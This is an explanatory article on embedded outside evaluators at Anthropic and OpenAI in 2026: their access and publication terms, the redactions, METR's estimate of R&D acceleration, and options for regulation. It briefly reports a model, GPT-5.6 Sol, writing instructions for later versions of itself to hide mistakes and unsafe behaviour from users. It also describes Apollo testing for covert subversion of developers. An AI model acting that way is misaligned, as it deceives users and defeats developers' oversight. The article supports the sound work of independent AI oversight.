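Most of the findings that led AI companies to hold back models in 2026 came from their own staff. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. These evaluators can learn much more than they could by testing a finished model, but the companies choose them, set the terms and decide how to act on what they find.

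The evaluation organisation METR had already tried something similar in an 11-week study at Anthropic. From that study, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Before METR published its report on November 5, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### Why evaluators want access before a model is finished

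An evaluator who receives a nearly finished model may find a fault but be unable to tell what caused it, or whether the developer has removed an earlier fault or only hidden it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. Evaluators who can see the training data and what the company rewarded have a better chance of telling whether this has happened.

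Some warning signs appear during training. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol started to write instructions telling later versions of itself to hide mistakes and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI published this itself, but an outsider who tested only the released model might never have seen those instructions.

Companies also use their strongest models internally before outsiders can buy them. Anthropic finished training three such models, known to METR as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the dates). A test shortly before public release comes too late to affect internal deployment, and a model that the company never releases may not get such a test.

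Outsiders had some access of this kind before. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models. That exercise lasted one month, whereas embedded evaluators stay longer and can trace a problem to its source.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September Amodei promised evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo described its terms in detail, so they are the most useful to compare with METR's at Anthropic.

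| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| What they may see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Code, data, training results and checkpoints, for agreed claims, models and periods |
| Whom they may interview | Anthropic encourages staff to treat them like colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo may suggest names |
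| What they may publish | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, without Anthropic's approval | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations |
| What the company may redact | Narrowly defined kinds of information | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions |
| What they may say about redactions | Whether they think a redaction was justified | How a redaction affects their conclusions |

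The biggest difference is who decides what to investigate. METR can follow up whatever it comes across in Anthropic's systems, whereas Apollo examines claims that it and OpenAI chose beforehand. OpenAI may also withhold information for security reasons or to protect intellectual property, though it promised not to withhold anything just because it was unfavourable.

Apollo has less freedom to use what employees tell it. It can't publish information from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes. But if an engineer told Apollo that a manager had ignored a warning nobody wrote down, and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how this limited its conclusions. The public knows what happened the night before *Challenger*'s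 launch largely because engineers gave this kind of account in testimony.

METR has more freedom at OpenAI than Apollo does, but only within a narrow field. It will look for bad behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful actions, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some of what it learns. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this arrangement looked much like contract work. He welcomed the four agreements but argued that they fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access, and reported that some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

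Anthropic doesn't give every evaluator METR's terms either. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a scheme with three levels:

- Evaluators at the first level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is at this level.
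- Evaluators at the second level receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, and they can dispute the redactions publicly.
- Evaluators at the third level have similar publication rights and employee-like access. METR was the only one there in October.

### Who pays

METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic pays for evaluations by Accenture, a consulting company with which it already runs a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic's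 own criteria rule out evaluators who depend on it financially, so whether Accenture qualifies depends on how much the joint business matters to such a large company.

Refusing payment does not make an evaluator fully independent, because the company can still decline to invite it back. METR's experience at Anthropic is mildly reassuring. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, citing, for example, a staff survey's small sample and framing. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. One case does not establish that evaluators can criticize a company without losing access, especially less well-known evaluators that would be easier to replace.

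### The negotiations over what evaluators could publish

Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that both companies were seeking strict control over publication as late as October 5. By October 8, Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators.

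The companies were afraid that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators. Another would have stopped evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR now works with both companies, so any such rule must apply to individuals rather than whole organisations. Having employees watch would be a more serious problem, since people are less likely to criticise a decision when a colleague is listening. On October 14, METR publicly asked companies to allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access.

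Anthropic told Reuters that the account of strict control did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, while the company kept the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, and said that it usually redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose major redactions. These replies are compatible with much of what Reuters' sources said, because a company that decides what counts as confidential can control much of a report without approving the text.

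The dispute is hard to settle because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. If a new method makes training much more efficient, rivals would want to know about it, but the method also affects how soon more dangerous models will arrive. METR's November report contained a lot of this kind of information.

### How METR measured the acceleration

METR began work on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) well before the new embedded arrangement, and the work was separate from it, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). For this assessment, METR had agreed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the company has under the October terms.

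METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of the acceleration came from AI doing research, and whether anything was likely to stop it. Between August 12 and October 29, its staff studied test scores for unreleased models, computing power, the efficiency of training methods, staff numbers and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees, under an agreed scope that left out especially sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data for them. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. METR therefore depended heavily on figures the company supplied.

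The main measurement used an index that combines results from many tests into one score. Anthropic adapted the index from one by the research organisation Epoch AI. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. Its estimate varied with the models and methods it used.

| Basis of the estimate | Current pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
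| Anthropic's index, with the newest unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without those models | 1.7 times |
| Index with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| Range across ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic would have made almost two years' progress in one year. But the index mostly covers tasks with clear answers, and models may be improving more slowly at work that is harder to check. The comparison also assumes that the earlier pace was normal, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 25% higher than METR measured, for example, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.5.

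METR was confident that the acceleration had not come from Anthropic increasing its training computing power more quickly. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, this means it would have risen by only about 20% without AI's help. METR thought other causes had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Employees told it that AI mainly helped human researchers and had not replaced them.

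Anthropic's staff gave much more dramatic estimates. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because people had answered with little effort. But individual employees could become 12 times as productive without the company's progress even tripling. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed is multiplied by

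1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/12)

If *f* is 55%, the result is about 2. The other 45% might include waiting for a large experiment to finish, which a faster programmer can't shorten.

METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail.

### What Anthropic read and what the public read

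METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, from the public version. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

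The redactions made no difference to Anthropic's executives, who had the full argument and could check it against their own records. They already had much of the evidence, so METR mainly gave them an outsider's interpretation of it. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

Everyone else has to trust METR's judgement. A senator who suspects METR of exaggerating, or of being too friendly to Anthropic, can't read the evidence to check. The public version may also make the conclusion look weaker than it is. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz took METR to be implying that it had a stronger case than it could publish.

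McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. This is a strong argument for hiding a training method, but a weaker one for hiding information that shows how fast progress is without showing how to achieve it. Outsiders can't tell how much of each Anthropic removed. A government body could read the full report without passing it to rivals, and Mowshowitz urged Congress to get it, by subpoena if necessary.

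Even so, the public learned more than it did about Richard Garwin's secret report on the supersonic airliner, which officials could misdescribe because nobody could contradict them. METR could correct Anthropic's account because it had read the private version of the company's risk report. The public version, released that August, said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research a good deal, but by less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but also said that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators.

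This small difference matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether progress has doubled in speed. Someone who read only the public version would have concluded that Anthropic had not reached that point, although the private version showed that the company itself was unsure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Only an outsider who could read both versions could have pointed this out.

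### Whether METR's report led Anthropic to delay its next model

On November 30, less than four weeks after METR published its report, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model. The order of events makes it unlikely that the report caused the delay.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 12 | METR's access begins |
| September 12 | Amodei calls on the industry to slow down |
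| October 26 | Anthropic's share prospectus discloses a delay to training |
| October 29 | METR's access ends |
| November 5 | METR publishes its report |
| November 30 | Amodei announces the delay |

The prospectus and Amodei were probably describing the same delay. If so, Anthropic had decided on it before METR finished its research, and the published report can't have been the reason for it.

METR could still have influenced the decision in conversation, since its researchers had been meeting frequently with Anthropic's staff for more than ten weeks before the date of the prospectus. But Anthropic said it needed the time to protect its models from theft and make them behave more reliably, and METR was studying neither problem. The company also had its own estimate of nearly 2 in August, and Amodei was already warning in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of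 AI. Hearing an outsider confirm what he already believed would have given him little reason to change his plans. Internal messages could overturn this conclusion if they show that someone moved the training date after seeing METR's early results.

The report may have had more effect on people outside the company. Mowshowitz wrote that it had led many readers to expect faster progress, which would be conceptual use. Some of those readers had based their forecasts only on public models, which did not clearly show that progress had accelerated. Cotra concluded from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that the company had probably already crossed its threshold for a dramatic acceleration. In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the research threshold. METR had been studying almost the same question, so it is more likely to have influenced that statement than to have influenced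 the delay.

### What would make companies act on the findings

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 2026) warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. Most of the autumn's negotiations were about access and publication. The terms that Anthropic, OpenAI and Apollo announced do not let evaluators stop a training run or a release.

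Apollo's answer is to have developers make specific claims about safety, which evaluators then try to confirm or disprove in public. Its work at OpenAI tests four:

- Training did not give models a reason to work covertly against their developers.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

A company that has endorsed a claim will find it harder to dismiss evidence that the claim is false. But these claims are easier to disprove than to confirm. Suppose Apollo reads 3,000 randomly chosen records of models at work inside OpenAI, would recognise any attempt at subversion, and finds none. It can then be about 95% confident that such attempts occur in fewer than one record in 1,000, since at that rate it would have a 5% chance of seeing none (0.999^3000). A million records could still contain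 nearly 1,000 attempts. The agreed list also leaves out dangers that nobody thought to make a claim about. Cotra worried that talk of verifying and auditing was premature, because companies rarely make claims precise enough to test and the study of how humans might lose control of AI is so new.

The small number of evaluators is also a problem. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with a company's internal documents. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he called the METR arrangement a pilot and said the real test was whether Anthropic would add evaluators as its models became more capable. Other security specialists quoted in the article were more enthusiastic.

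### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compared its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). The daily work is similar, since bank examiners and embedded evaluators both see ordinary records over a long period and can notice problems that a bank or an AI company would not choose to report. Krell pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate, and that bank supervision has decades of established practice.

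A more important difference is that bank examiners work for the government. A bank can't choose friendlier examiners or end their access, and their agency can order it to correct the problems they find. METR works inside Anthropic only with the company's permission and can't order it to change anything. But METR can warn the public about a danger by publishing its findings. Bank examiners normally keep theirs confidential, so a bank can be forced to change without the public ever knowing why.

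### Voluntary promises and legal duties

In late September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a White House accord promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI presented its November agreements as a way to keep this promise. But the accord is voluntary. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) observed that, without uniform rules, evaluators face possible conflicts of interest and a lopsided balance of power with the companies they assess.

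The European Union has much stronger powers on paper. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about a general-purpose AI model and evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the European market, or withdraw the model from that market. These powers mainly cover models offered in Europe, so they are a weaker check on models that American companies use only internally, the kind in which METR found its clearest signs of acceleration.

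California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments. It does not require them to use outside evaluators, so a company can meet this duty by reporting that it used none.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced Anthropic's delay, outlined a federal law that would go further. The law would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human involvement, and control the overall pace of the most advanced development. If Congress made embedded evaluators compulsory, a company could no longer end their access when it disliked a report.

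Enforcing a speed limit would require measuring the speed. METR had 11 weeks and unusually good data, and it still thought the true pace could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one. Neither Anthropic nor a regulator could have proved whether the company was within a limit of twice the earlier pace. The result would depend on who had the burden of proof, as it did for the engineers who wanted to stop the *Challenger* launch.

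A federal law could also weaken existing protections. An earlier draft bill from Anthropic leaked in October, and Zvi Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law. Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that it would also have made it extremely hard for the federal government to block a company's model.

A more modest law could require companies to reply to evaluators, as already happens in American aviation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't order anyone to follow its advice. When the Secretary of Transportation receives its recommendations, though, the secretary must answer within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. If AI companies had the same duty, with a deadline before the release, their executives could still go ahead against an evaluator's advice, but they would have to explain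 why in writing before anyone knew the outcome.
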